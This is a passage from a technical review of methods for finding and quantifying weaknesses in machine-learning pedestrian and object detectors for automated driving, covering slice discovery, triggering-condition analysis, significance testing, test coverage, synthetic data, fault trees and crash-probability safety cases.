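Wrong labels multiply the gap in error rates between the slice and everything else by *p* + *q* − 1, so the correction divides the measured gap by that factor. If the factor is close to zero, the labels give almost no information about what belongs in the slice, and the method discards the slice as invalid.

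To estimate *p* and *q*, people checked 60 pictures for each value of each attribute. For pairs of attributes, the method combines the two attributes' estimates, so no new checks are needed. The full formula also has terms for cases in which CLIP and the component under test tend to fail on the same pictures, as both might when a figure is hard to see in the dark. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that such overlaps occur, but left the terms out of the calculation because measuring them would take too much human work.

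Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the correction on invented tables with 200,000 rows and nine attributes, where they knew the truth. With good labels, the ordinary search and the corrected search both found nearly all the slices that a search with perfect labels finds. With poor labels, the ordinary search found only a few of these slices, while the corrected search found most of them but also reported more false ones. The final version of the method merges the lists from both searches. The corrected error rates were either close to the truth or too high, and the researchers consider overestimates preferable to underestimates in a safety analysis.

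### Hats, pedestrians and railway tracks

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran their first test on real images with CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They tested a vision transformer, a common type of image network, whose task was to recognise that each photograph shows a person. It failed on 5.6 per cent of them. People had already labelled CelebA with 40 attributes, so the researchers could compare their results with those from nearly perfect labels.

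The seven worst slices all involved hats. The network often classified these photographs as "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69 per cent. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38 per cent, and the correction raised it to 61 per cent. The seven slices included the six worst according to the human labels. Without the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, an attribute that CLIP labels inaccurately, and the corrected search rejected this slice as invalid.

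The correction was less accurate for some of the other slices. For people with hats and no beard, the true rate was 51 per cent, the uncorrected rate 33 per cent and the corrected rate 69 per cent, so the corrected rate was as far above the true rate as the uncorrected rate was below it. Across the seven slices, the corrected rate was closer to the true rate than the uncorrected rate was in five, but it was too high in six. An engineer can use such estimates to decide where to look first, but should measure the error rate again, with human labels, before quoting it in a safety case.

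Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three clustering methods on the same photographs. Domino's worst group contained 64 per cent of the network's errors and had descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight, which clusters images in the feature space of the component under test, found 4,050 photographs with an error rate of 92 per cent but does not describe them. SVM FD produced a single group and described it as a person wearing a hat, which is correct but leaves out the combinations that made the network perform worse. None of the three groups overlapped much with the slices from the human labels.

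This comparison favours the method with fixed attributes, because those attributes also defined the right answers. A clustering method would have scored badly for finding a real weakness that the attributes didn't cover. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that clustering can reveal such weaknesses, and suggest using it alongside their own method once the descriptions it produces improve.

The next tests were on pedestrians, with three networks and three public datasets. One network was a detector like the invented car's, and the other two mark the pixels that belong to each object. For all three, an error means that the network's output overlapped too little with the real pedestrian. The average rates below are calculated from the published figures for the slices.

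| Network and dataset | Average error rate | Worst of the top five slices | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN on BDD100k (US roads) | 6% | partly hidden, not blurry (319 people) | 22% |
| SETR on Cityscapes (mostly German cities) | 1.5% | adult, dark skin (690 people) | 10% |
| Panoptic-FCN on RailSem19 (railway scenes) | 64% | young, dark skin (173 people) | 100% |

Some of this is plausible and useful. Partly hidden people are hard to detect, and BDD100k has human labels for occlusion, so the occlusion half of the first description doesn't depend on CLIP. A higher error rate for people with dark skin would be a safety problem and an injustice, and a developer who learned of it should investigate at once.

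The labels behind these results are weak, however, so the slices may reflect the labelling as much as the detector. All five of the top slices for BDD100k include "not blurry", and it would be odd for a detector to have more trouble with sharp pictures than with blurred ones. When people checked CLIP's labels, only 48 per cent of the pedestrians labelled "not blurry" were sharp, and 71 per cent of those labelled "blurry" were blurred. The factor *p* + *q* − 1 is therefore 0.19, and the correction multiplies any observed difference by about five. With 60 checks per value, each percentage could easily be off by six points, which would move the factor to anywhere between 0.07 and 0.31.

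The label "dark skin" was correct for 55 per cent of the labelled pedestrians in Cityscapes, and "young" for 42 per cent of those in RailSem19. The last row gives an error rate of 100 per cent, which Gannamaneni and colleagues list as 46 percentage points worse than the average of 64 per cent, although those figures add up to 110. The corrected rate seems to have exceeded 100 per cent, and the software presumably capped it. The experiments show that the method runs on real driving data and produces leads in plain language, but someone would have to label a few hundred of these pedestrians by hand before the leads could count as findings.

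### When the list of attributes is too short

Better labels would not help with a weakness that the list doesn't cover. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is why they looked only at missed pedestrians. False detections can come from a statue, a poster or a coat on a hook, so a list for them would have to describe almost everything in a street.

Chen and colleagues have a language model write the list of attributes. Their system, HiBug2, prompts the model for attributes of the object, its background and the image as a whole, and also shows it pairs of images from the dataset and asks how they differ. HiBug2 then labels every image and searches combinations of attributes, ignoring those with fewer than ten images. The 50 crouching pedestrians would be a large enough group to include, provided the model had listed posture. With the wider list, engineers may have to sort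 through thousands of combinations.

Some weaknesses don't fit into a list of attributes. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, gives the example of a bicycle partly hidden by a person. The tags "bicycle" and "hidden" don't record what is hiding it, so the method uses whole sentences. A language model generates descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the images. A second model, which can process images, then rates how well each object fits each sentence, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a sentence only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the errors showed no steady trend, and "cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples to judge.

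To compare methods, three researchers at Apple defined 21 kinds of detection error in public datasets, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to these and to a similar set for segmentation. For each kind of error, Zhang and colleagues checked the ten objects that each method ranked highest. Their method was correct for 73 per cent of these on average, compared with 63 per cent for HiBug2 and 28 per cent for a clustering method adapted to detectors. Their method needed 102 sentences, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags.

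The real advantage may be smaller or larger than this. Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the defined kinds with correct answers, which removed the unexplained misses that make up much of a real test set. In a further comparison, the language model that had written their sentences also judged whether the descriptions matched the defined errors. A retraining experiment gives better evidence that at least one weakness was real. Retraining a detector with extra weight on images that fitted the bicycle sentence raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycles raised it to 28.6.

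*CB-SLICE* (2026) does without the outside labeller. It applies to networks that first predict named concepts and then base their decision on those concepts alone, so any systematic error must show up in the concepts. The makers of the invented car would have to rebuild their detector in this form to use it.

### Slices that the test set barely contains

A search can only rank what is in the data, and it ranks by frequency and error rate unless it is given a measure of importance. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, adds risk to the ranking. It fixes the slices in advance and gives each a weight that rises with the severity of a miss, how often the condition occurs and how likely people are to trust the detector too much. The weight falls if the condition is easy to detect. Images in several heavily weighted slices are inspected first. Under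 this scheme, the 50 crouching pedestrians could rank above the 400 at dusk.

Hüger tried this on 1,000 street images and a small, ready-made detector. Among the 200 images with the highest risk, 98.5 per cent contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34 per cent of 200 random images. This difference is weak evidence for the method, because only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any risk slice, so a random selection was unlikely to score much above 37 per cent. The detector was also too poor for a fair trial, which would need one that usually works. It missed about nine pedestrians in ten in both selections, and a slightly smaller share in the risky selection than in the random one.

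The count of images per slice is more informative. Only two of the 1,000 images were night scenes and three had glare. The ranking selected both night scenes, which made up 1 per cent of the selection, and no ranking could have found more. Hüger therefore wants every test report to state which slices have too few images to support a conclusion. The shortage also affected the weights, since Hüger gave glare and blur lower weights partly because they were rare in the data.

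Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues fill such gaps with artificial images in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023). They use a text-to-image model to generate images from written descriptions of subgroups, and search for descriptions whose images the component handles badly. The makers of the invented car could generate a thousand images of people crouching at dusk this way. Gannamaneni and colleagues object that generated images differ from those of a real camera, which can bias the result. The makers would therefore still need photographs of real people crouching at dusk to confirm what they found.

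## Finding the conditions that trigger failures

A slice search can report that the detector misses people who are partly hidden at dusk, because both attributes are on its list. If the detector also misses people just after rain, when the wet road reflects headlights, but wet roads are not on the list, those misses are scattered across other slices. One way to find them is to work out how many misses the known conditions should produce, then look at the scenes where the detector did worse than that.

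### Looking at what the known conditions don't explain

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues turned this idea, which they had first presented in 2021, into a procedure. Most of them worked at the German car parts maker Bosch. They tested a neural network that detects objects with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They collected the data with four lidars on the roof of a car, mostly on European motorways.

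The procedure starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from influences to effects. Each effect has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its influences. The diagram is based on the knowledge of two experts. In it, weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (part of the object lies outside the sensor's view) then affect whether the detector misses an object.

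Only the probabilities in the tables are learned, and this is done simply by counting. If the detector misses 300 of 1,000 heavily hidden cars in the training data, the table entry for such cars is 30 per cent. Adee and colleagues used a random 80 per cent of the data for counting and kept the rest for testing.

For each object in the test data, Adee and colleagues looked up the probability of the observed outcome. Missing a car is unsurprising if it was heavily hidden, but might have a probability of only 2 per cent if it was in plain view. The p-value of an outcome is the share of training outcomes that were at least as improbable. An outcome counts as rare if its p-value is below 5 per cent, a threshold taken from earlier research and not from a safety target. The procedure selects a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects have rare outcomes, so one rare outcome is enough in a scene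 with fewer than 20 objects.

On average this selected 3.7 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts looked at 62 scenes selected for surprising results about misses. They attributed 29 to chance and saw a possible new condition in the other 33. They cited dense traffic and vehicle size 20 times each, and cars on a trailer five times. Eight times they suspected that the labels were wrong, in which case the detector may have been right. At this step, people looking at the scenes add conditions to the analysis that nobody had listed.

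The last step is to add the proposed condition to the network, learn the tables again and repeat the test. If the condition matters, fewer scenes should be surprising. Adding a condition requires labels for it throughout the dataset, so Adee and colleagues tried only three conditions that were already labelled. They also tried removing truncation.

| Change to the network | Change in the number of surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
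|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | rejected |
| Driving on a motorway or in a city affects misses | −4.2% | inconclusive |
| Whether the vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | inconclusive |

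The experts were right to be cautious about city driving, which made up only 863 of about 200,500 data points. (Elsewhere the article gives the size of the dataset as about 20,000.)

The result for traffic density is plausible, but it doesn't show that the procedure can find something unknown, because the article's introduction already names traffic density as a likely influence on lidar. Cars on trailers would have been a more novel discovery, but there were no labels to test it with. New drives would also have made a stronger test, because the experts got their ideas from the same dataset that Adee and colleagues used for the retest, so a pattern peculiar to those drives could have passed.

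### How many misses are too many

The Bosch procedure leaves it to the experts to recognise chance. A standard significance test puts a number on it.

Suppose the makers of the invented car build a similar network for their pedestrian detector. They have 200 scenes from just after rain, with one pedestrian in each, and the network, which has no entry for wet roads, predicts a miss rate of 5 per cent. That would be about 10 misses, but the detector makes 22. If the true rate were 5 per cent and the scenes were independent, the probability of 22 or more misses would be

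P(X ≥ 22) = Σ<sub>k=22…200</sub> C(200, *k*) × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>200−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. Chance is a poor explanation, and the engineers should investigate wet roads.

This reasoning works if they had wet roads in mind before they looked at the results. If a program instead tries 1,000 conditions, each with 200 scenes, and none of the conditions affects the detector, about 44 will still look significant at the 5 per cent level. A condition needs at least 16 misses to pass the test, and the probability of 16 or more by chance is 4.4 per cent. In nearly four out of ten such searches, at least one condition would have 22 or more misses.

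The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each condition then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which takes at least 25 misses. This limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to at most 5 per cent, but the wet-road condition, with 22 misses, no longer meets the threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a milder remedy that allows some false alarms but keeps them to at most 5 per cent of the reported conditions on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00005, and reports that condition and all those before it.

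To see what the corrections cost, suppose 20 of the 1,000 conditions are real weaknesses that raise the miss rate from 5 to 11 per cent. The average results would be roughly these:

| Rule | Misses needed in 200 scenes | False alarms among 980 harmless conditions | Weaknesses found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 43 | 19 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 22 | fewer than 1 | 11 |
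| Bonferroni | 25 | almost none | 6 |

With the strictest rule, the makers would overlook 14 conditions in which the detector misses people more than twice as often as it should. A false alarm at this stage means an engineer spends some time looking at pictures, so it makes sense to start without a correction and then test each of the 62 candidates on 200 new scenes. That would leave about 2 false alarms and 17 of the weaknesses. A safety case should quote the results from the new scenes, because the makers used the first set to choose the candidates.

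The calculations also assume that each scene is a separate piece of evidence. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this assumption can affect the results. They tested a lidar detector that rejects its own uncertain detections. They chose the cut-off for rejection in one condition, such as clear weather, and checked whether the share of wrong detections stayed within a limit in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer. But neighbouring frames show the same cars from almost the same place, and when they counted each recording as one observation, only 5 tests did.

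They also calculated that such a test needs at least 299 independent recordings, all without a wrong detection, to choose a cut-off that keeps the share of wrong detections below 1 per cent with a 5 per cent risk of error. The validation part of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. For the invented car, 22 misses would be strong evidence about wet roads if they came from 22 different drives, but not if they came from two drives on the same evening.

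### When a condition only accompanies the misses

Even a reliable association can suggest the wrong remedy. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), Gansch, Putze and colleagues take up the Bosch work and illustrate this with made-up figures for a camera's object detector. The detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects overall but only 4.8 per cent of brightly lit ones, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image. But about 82 per cent of the bright cases are sunny, compared with 60 per cent of all cases, and the detector does better in sunshine anyway.

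To find the effect of brightness itself, Gansch and colleagues keep the weather as it is and make everything bright. The miss rates for bright objects are 4 per cent in sun, 8 per cent in rain and 10.5 per cent in snow, which gives

0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

so more light on its own makes the detector slightly worse. In their example, a step that brightens the images raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while one that moves them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent. The differences are small, but the engineer who relied on the correlation would have made the car less safe.

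The correct answer depends on an arrow from weather to brightness. If the experts forget to draw it, the calculation reproduces the mistake. Gansch and colleagues still prefer to have experts draw the diagram and to estimate the probabilities from data, as in the earlier work. They leave learning the arrows from data to future research.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a learned model for more of the analysis. The model learns how eight attributes, such as weather, time of day, brightness and blur, relate to a detector's errors, using 6,127 examples from the US driving dataset BDD100K. It can find which of these attributes matter, but it can't identify conditions outside the eight.

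### Conditions missing from the test data

A significance test cannot flag a condition that is missing from the test data, and a condition with few examples is hard to judge. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore reports a lack of evidence separately from a poor result. It divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations and estimates the detector's performance in each, with a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate.

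Their detector found 65 per cent of the people in BDD100K's validation images. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22. The method estimates that detection rate as 25 per cent, because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. This hardly changes an estimate based on thousands of examples, but the images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Dividing detections by examples would give a rate of zero, whereas the method gives 33 per cent and marks the figure as very uncertain.

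A low estimate with little uncertainty means the detector needs work, and high uncertainty means its makers need more data. Herd and colleagues put fog at dawn or dusk in the high-uncertainty group. Yet if the 22 people were independent cases, a detector that normally finds 65 per cent would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding 5 or fewer, so a real weakness is likely. The caveat about recordings applies here too, since several of the 22 may be in the same picture. The method uses data to estimate performance in each situation, but it takes the list of situations from the dataset's existing labels.

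Other methods look for gaps in the test set. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses data-quality metrics, which score the test set rather than the component. One metric counts how many of all possible pairs of labels, such as "rain" and "truck", occur together in at least one image. If the score is too low, engineers add images with the missing pairs and check whether the component does worse on them.

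In Sahu and Carlan's railway example, a network marked the pixels that belong to the track and other parts of the scene. The test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. It had no foggy images, but this didn't lower the score because fog was not among the labels. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct areas fell from 58 to 44 per cent. A single image is also enough to cover a pair, so a test set can score nearly 100 per cent with almost no images of a dangerous combination.

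Sahu and Carlan's other example was a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.3 per cent of them in the original images and 32.6 per cent after artificial snow was added. Such a drop is weaker evidence that the new images are good test cases than they suggest, because almost any network fails if the images are bad enough. Random noise cut the overlap in the railway example to about 5 per cent. The drop for snow is a reason to photograph stop signs in real snow, and Sahu and Carlan say that artificial test data need more research. People chose the labels and a program counted the pairs, so no learned model did the analysis.

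**Situation coverage** starts from the conditions instead of the data. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to deteriorated cameras. With the help of experts, engineers list what can go wrong with a camera and give each problem two or three levels. The problems that arise in use are dirt, knocks, a shifted camera, obstructions, scratches and vehicle dynamics. Combining their levels gives 144 combinations, and removing the contradictory ones leaves 108. Each of these becomes part of a safety requirement, for example that the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away despite a slightly scratched lens.

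Listing combinations of problems in a grid shows gaps before anyone collects an image, but the grid soon becomes too large to manage. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the problems into five groups and make a grid for each, with 252 rows in total. A scratched lens in poor light appears in none of them, because scratches and light are in different groups. A single grid for everything would have about 81 million rows. The method uses no machine learning, and the article proposes it without testing it in an experiment.

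### Generating the missing scenes

Makers who know what is missing can wait for the right weather or produce the scenes artificially. Artificial scenes also help to separate causes, because an engineer can change the light and leave the weather alone. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses this control to test fewer combinations of conditions. Seven conditions with two values each have 128 combinations, but a fractional factorial design, a standard plan for experiments, can estimate the separate effect of each condition from as few as 8. A statistical analysis then divides the variation in the network's errors among the conditions. With so few combinations, engineers can mistake the joint effect of two conditions for the effect of a third, which matters for a detector that fails only when dusk and occlusion coincide.

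A program can also search for scenes that cause errors. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that describe what a camera sees inside a car. The program changes and recombines features such as the lighting, the luggage and the driver's seat belt, and keeps the scenes that the system describes worst. It produced failures up to ten times as often as random scenes did. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm and conventional graphics software draws the scenes, so the generator isn't a learned model, although a learned model supplies the shapes of the human bodies.

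Learned image generators need less preparation, since a written description can replace a 3D model, but their output may lack variety. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a generator of pedestrian crossings whose results looked realistic but varied less than real behaviour. A generator trained on few images of crouching people may leave the same gap as the test set it is supposed to complete.

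It is harder to establish whether the failures are real. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tests vehicle detectors on 5,453 generated aerial images. Training three types of detector on each of three real datasets produced nine detectors, all of which did worse on urban scenes than their own average. After extra training on real photographs from the weak categories, such as views of Miami, eight of the nine improved, by up to 13 percentage points. Panev and colleagues conclude that the generated images predict real weaknesses. However, they measured the improvements on the generated images, so the results show that real photographs help with generated cities without establishing that the detectors had trouble with real ones.

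*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) directly compares how often detectors miss real and generated objects. The comparison started with 179 photographs of roads with a real object lying in the way. An image generator replaced each object with strange new ones, based on up to four random dictionary words, and people removed the failed attempts, leaving 3,539 images. Grounding DINO, one of the detectors tested, looks for whatever a written prompt describes. With the prompt "object", it missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14 per cent) and 582 of the generated ones (16 per cent).

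The failures also tended to occur in the same places for real and generated objects. Some scenes almost always led to misses with both, while most led to none. An object's position mattered more than what the object was. This is good evidence that generated objects can reveal real weaknesses that depend on location and background, which the real and generated versions of each scene shared. It is weaker evidence for weaknesses that depend on the object itself, such as a pedestrian's posture. On a stricter measure that also considers how tightly the boxes fit, Grounding DINO's score fell from 0.55 for real objects to 0.20 for generated ones. Mütze and colleagues suspect that the generated objects weren't realistic enough.

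## Connecting a weakness to hazards, requirements and fault trees

Suppose further tests confirm that the invented car's detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians who are partly hidden at dusk. A safety engineer still can't do much with that figure without knowing how often the car will meet such people, whether it would hit them, and which part of the system should prevent a collision. To answer these questions, someone has to link the slice to a hazard, a safety requirement and a place in the car's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its sensors, software and brakes.

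### How much of the danger comes from dusk

The slice contains 400 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test set, or 4 per cent, but 80 of the 500 misses, or 16 per cent. On the road, the share of misses depends on how often the car meets such people. If they make up 10 per cent of the pedestrians it meets, the slice accounts for

(0.10 × 20%) / (0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 4.4%) ≈ 34%

of all misses. If they make up 1 per cent, it accounts for only about 4 per cent. The same detector can therefore have a serious dusk problem in one town and a minor one in another.

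The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues computes a weighted average of this kind and updates both the detection rates and the weights as driving data come in. A car can collect the data in shadow mode, where the component runs but has no influence on the driving. If the software estimates an 80 per cent probability of dusk and 20 per cent of daylight, the method counts a miss as 0.8 of a miss at dusk and 0.2 of a miss in daylight. In their test on BDD100K, the weighted detection rate for people equalled the plain average, as expected, since the weights evidently came from the same images. Weighting can correct an unrepresentative test set only if the weights come from another source, such as data collected on the road.

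Many misses also endanger nobody. Suppose an engineer goes through the 80 images and finds that 30 of the people are more than 40 metres away, and another 38 are closer but on the pavement and not heading for the road. The other 12 are in the car's path. Of these, 4 are less than half visible, and the makers' requirement covers only people who are at least half visible. The detector can miss those 4 without violating the requirement, so they reveal an insufficiency of specification. The makers have to extend the requirement, or have the car slow down where parked vans could hide someone, because retraining alone won't close that gap.

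Each of the 12 misses comes from a single image, and the requirement tolerates five misses in a row, so 12 misses do not mean 12 collisions. If misses were independent, the detector would miss a person in six given consecutive frames with a probability of 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or about 1 in 16,000. But a van that hides someone in one frame usually hides her in the next as well. If the detector always misses the same one person in five, the probability is 1 in 5. The makers can't tell from a test set of single images where the true probability lies between these extremes, so they need video.

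### Naming the hazard

Safety engineers often look for hazards with guidewords, which are short prompts to consider how a function could go wrong. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP, a guideword method from the chemical industry. For the whole vehicle, the guidewords can be as simple as omission (the car doesn't do something it should), commission (it does something it shouldn't) and incorrect (it does the right thing wrongly). The dusk slice leads to an omission, "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path", which is already in the car's hazard analysis.

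When perception misses a person, the car enters what Molloy and McDermid call a hazardous internal system state before it fails to brake. Its model of its surroundings differs significantly from reality, and the software that decides when to brake has no other source to check the model against, so even a flawless decision algorithm will drive on. Engineers derive requirements from the hazard and pass them down to perception. For example, the hazard of unwanted emergency braking leads to a limit on false detections.

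Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers had reason to expect them. They keep the threshold for accuracy apart from the threshold for safety, since an output can be accurate and still cause danger. This gives four hazard contribution modes, with these examples:

| | Accurate but hazardous | Hazardous with an error |
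|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to a line that roadworks have made obsolete | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid another aircraft, as it learned to, where the rules of the air require both to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

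The missed pedestrian closely resembles the woman in front of the hedge. By these definitions, misses at dusk were unexpected while nobody had seen them in validation, and finding the dusk slice makes them expected because the 20 per cent miss rate is now in the test results. This matters because Smith and colleagues suggest mainly preventive work during development for expected modes, and more reliance on detection and recovery in operation for unexpected ones.

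The table also shows a limit of slice discovery. A search for groups of errors cannot find the obsolete line if the labels also treat it as a lane marking, because the output then agrees with the label, so someone has to think of roadworks. Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to thinking and do not claim they are complete. Assigning a weakness to one of them still takes judgement.

### A place in the fault tree

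Ordinary fault trees deal mainly with things that break. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, presented at a 2023 symposium, Marc Zeller of Siemens extends them to cover a detector that works as designed but is inadequate in some conditions. He starts from component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree and engineers join these trees along the connections in the architecture. He then adds countermeasures and "deficiencies". A deficiency combines an insufficiency with the condition that triggers it. The result is a component fault and deficiency tree.

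A patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), describes how the pieces fit together. An "or" gate joins a component's failures and deficiencies, and an "and" gate joins the result to the countermeasure. For this logic to work, the countermeasure's entry has to stand for the case in which it doesn't help. If the makers of the invented car added a radar, a small tree might read:

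- The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. Any one of these is enough:
  - The brakes do not respond (failure).
  - Both the camera's path and the radar let the pedestrian through:
    - The camera's path provides no detection for more than five frames, for either of two reasons:
      - No image reaches the detector (failure).
      - A person is partly hidden at dusk, and the detector is weak on such people (deficiency).
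    - The radar does not report the person either (countermeasure fails).

A program can then list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. Here they are the brake failure alone, the lost image together with a radar miss, and the dusk deficiency together with a radar miss. Without the radar, the dusk deficiency would be a cut set by itself, meaning the car would have no protection against it.

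Zeller tried the method on a small rover with ultrasonic distance sensors and a camera network that detects pedestrians. The analysis covered two hazards, collision and unintended stopping. The engineers attached the trees to the rover's existing architecture model, which helps keep the two consistent. Zeller reports that the method worked and helped system engineers and safety experts communicate, but the presentation includes no measured comparison with an ordinary analysis.

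Putting probabilities into such a tree is harder. According to the patent, engineers can give each deficiency a probability and calculate how likely the hazard is. But Zeller's presentation lists quantifying deficiencies as an open problem, with no approach yet available. For example, a connector has a failure rate per hour, while the dusk slice has a miss rate per pedestrian. Suppose a partly hidden person steps into the car's path at dusk once in 1,000 hours of driving. The rate of dangerous misses is then 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour if misses persist from frame to frame, but about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, or about 3,000 times lower, if they are independent.

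Conditions can also influence each other, which is hard to represent in a tree that treats its branches as independent. For example, dusk and rain can coincide, and either might weaken both the detector and its backup. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, because fault trees and Bayesian networks have trouble with interrelated conditions in perception.

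### From missed frames to a crash

Carmakers state safety goals for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum crash rate, while the developers of a detector report how many objects it finds. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that earlier safety cases didn't explain how one affects the other. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for that part of the argument. For each dangerous situation, it splits the probability of a crash caused by misperception into three factors:

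P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous misses | situation) × P(crash | situation and dangerous misses)

The situation might be "a pedestrian steps out ahead". Its exposure normally doesn't depend on the choice of detector. The detector matters mostly through the probability of dangerous misses, which the template divides further by conditions that affect perception but not the driving, such as light or the colour of an object:

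P(dangerous misses | situation) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(dangerous misses | situation, condition *j*) × P(condition *j* | situation)

A weak slice such as "partly hidden at dusk" is one of the conditions *j* in this sum. It has its own miss rate and frequency, and a change in either changes the calculated crash rate.

Salay and colleagues analysed a lidar detector in one situation, where a car is stopped ahead. The automated vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h, and the detector processes 10 frames a second. Tracking software follows objects from frame to frame and loses a car only after nine successive misses. The researchers used physics and simulation to calculate that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames. To be cautious, they assumed that any 14 misses among the 55 frames of the longest approach would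 cause a crash.

They separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. Because the test frames are only a sample, they used upper bounds at 99 per cent confidence:

| | Crowded scenes | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 2.06 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
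| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 4.3% | 97.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the products gives an upper bound of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one stopped car every 500 metres, which makes the bound one crash in 5,000 kilometres. No carmaker could accept that rate, but it is a cautious upper bound rather than an estimate of the actual rate.

Crowded scenes contribute 89 per cent of the bound, a share Salay and colleagues call dominant. Yet the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in crowded scenes than elsewhere. Without the allowance for sampling error, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10 million for 14 or more misses in a crowded scene and 6 in 10 million in other scenes. Crowded scenes dominate only because just 67 crowded frames were tested, which makes the allowance large. The obvious next step is to test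 more of them, because retraining the detector on crowds instead might address a weakness that doesn't exist.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car in one frame may miss it in every frame. For such a car, 14 misses would be about as likely as one, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, also account for severity. In their example, a car travelling at 54 km/h brakes gently for a stationary vehicle over 15 seconds, which they divide into 150 steps. If the braking is interrupted for fewer than 19 steps in total, the car does not crash, regardless of when the interruptions occur. Interruptions totalling more than 2.29 seconds can cause injuries, and more than 3.57 seconds can lead to a crash in S3, the highest severity class. To avoid simulating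 every possible sequence, Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a theorem that, for any set of short interruptions, some single interruption of the same total length is at least as bad. Their method then works back from dangerous braking patterns to error patterns in each module, which become the entries in a fault tree.

These limits can't simply be copied to another car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume brakes that can slow the car at 8 m/s², while the vehicle in the ISCaP study reaches only 2.86 m/s². The severity classes are for people wearing seat belts in the front of the car. An impact at 5 m/s (18 km/h) counts as harmless for them but can badly injure a pedestrian, so the makers of the invented car would need injury data for pedestrians.

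### Working down from a safety target

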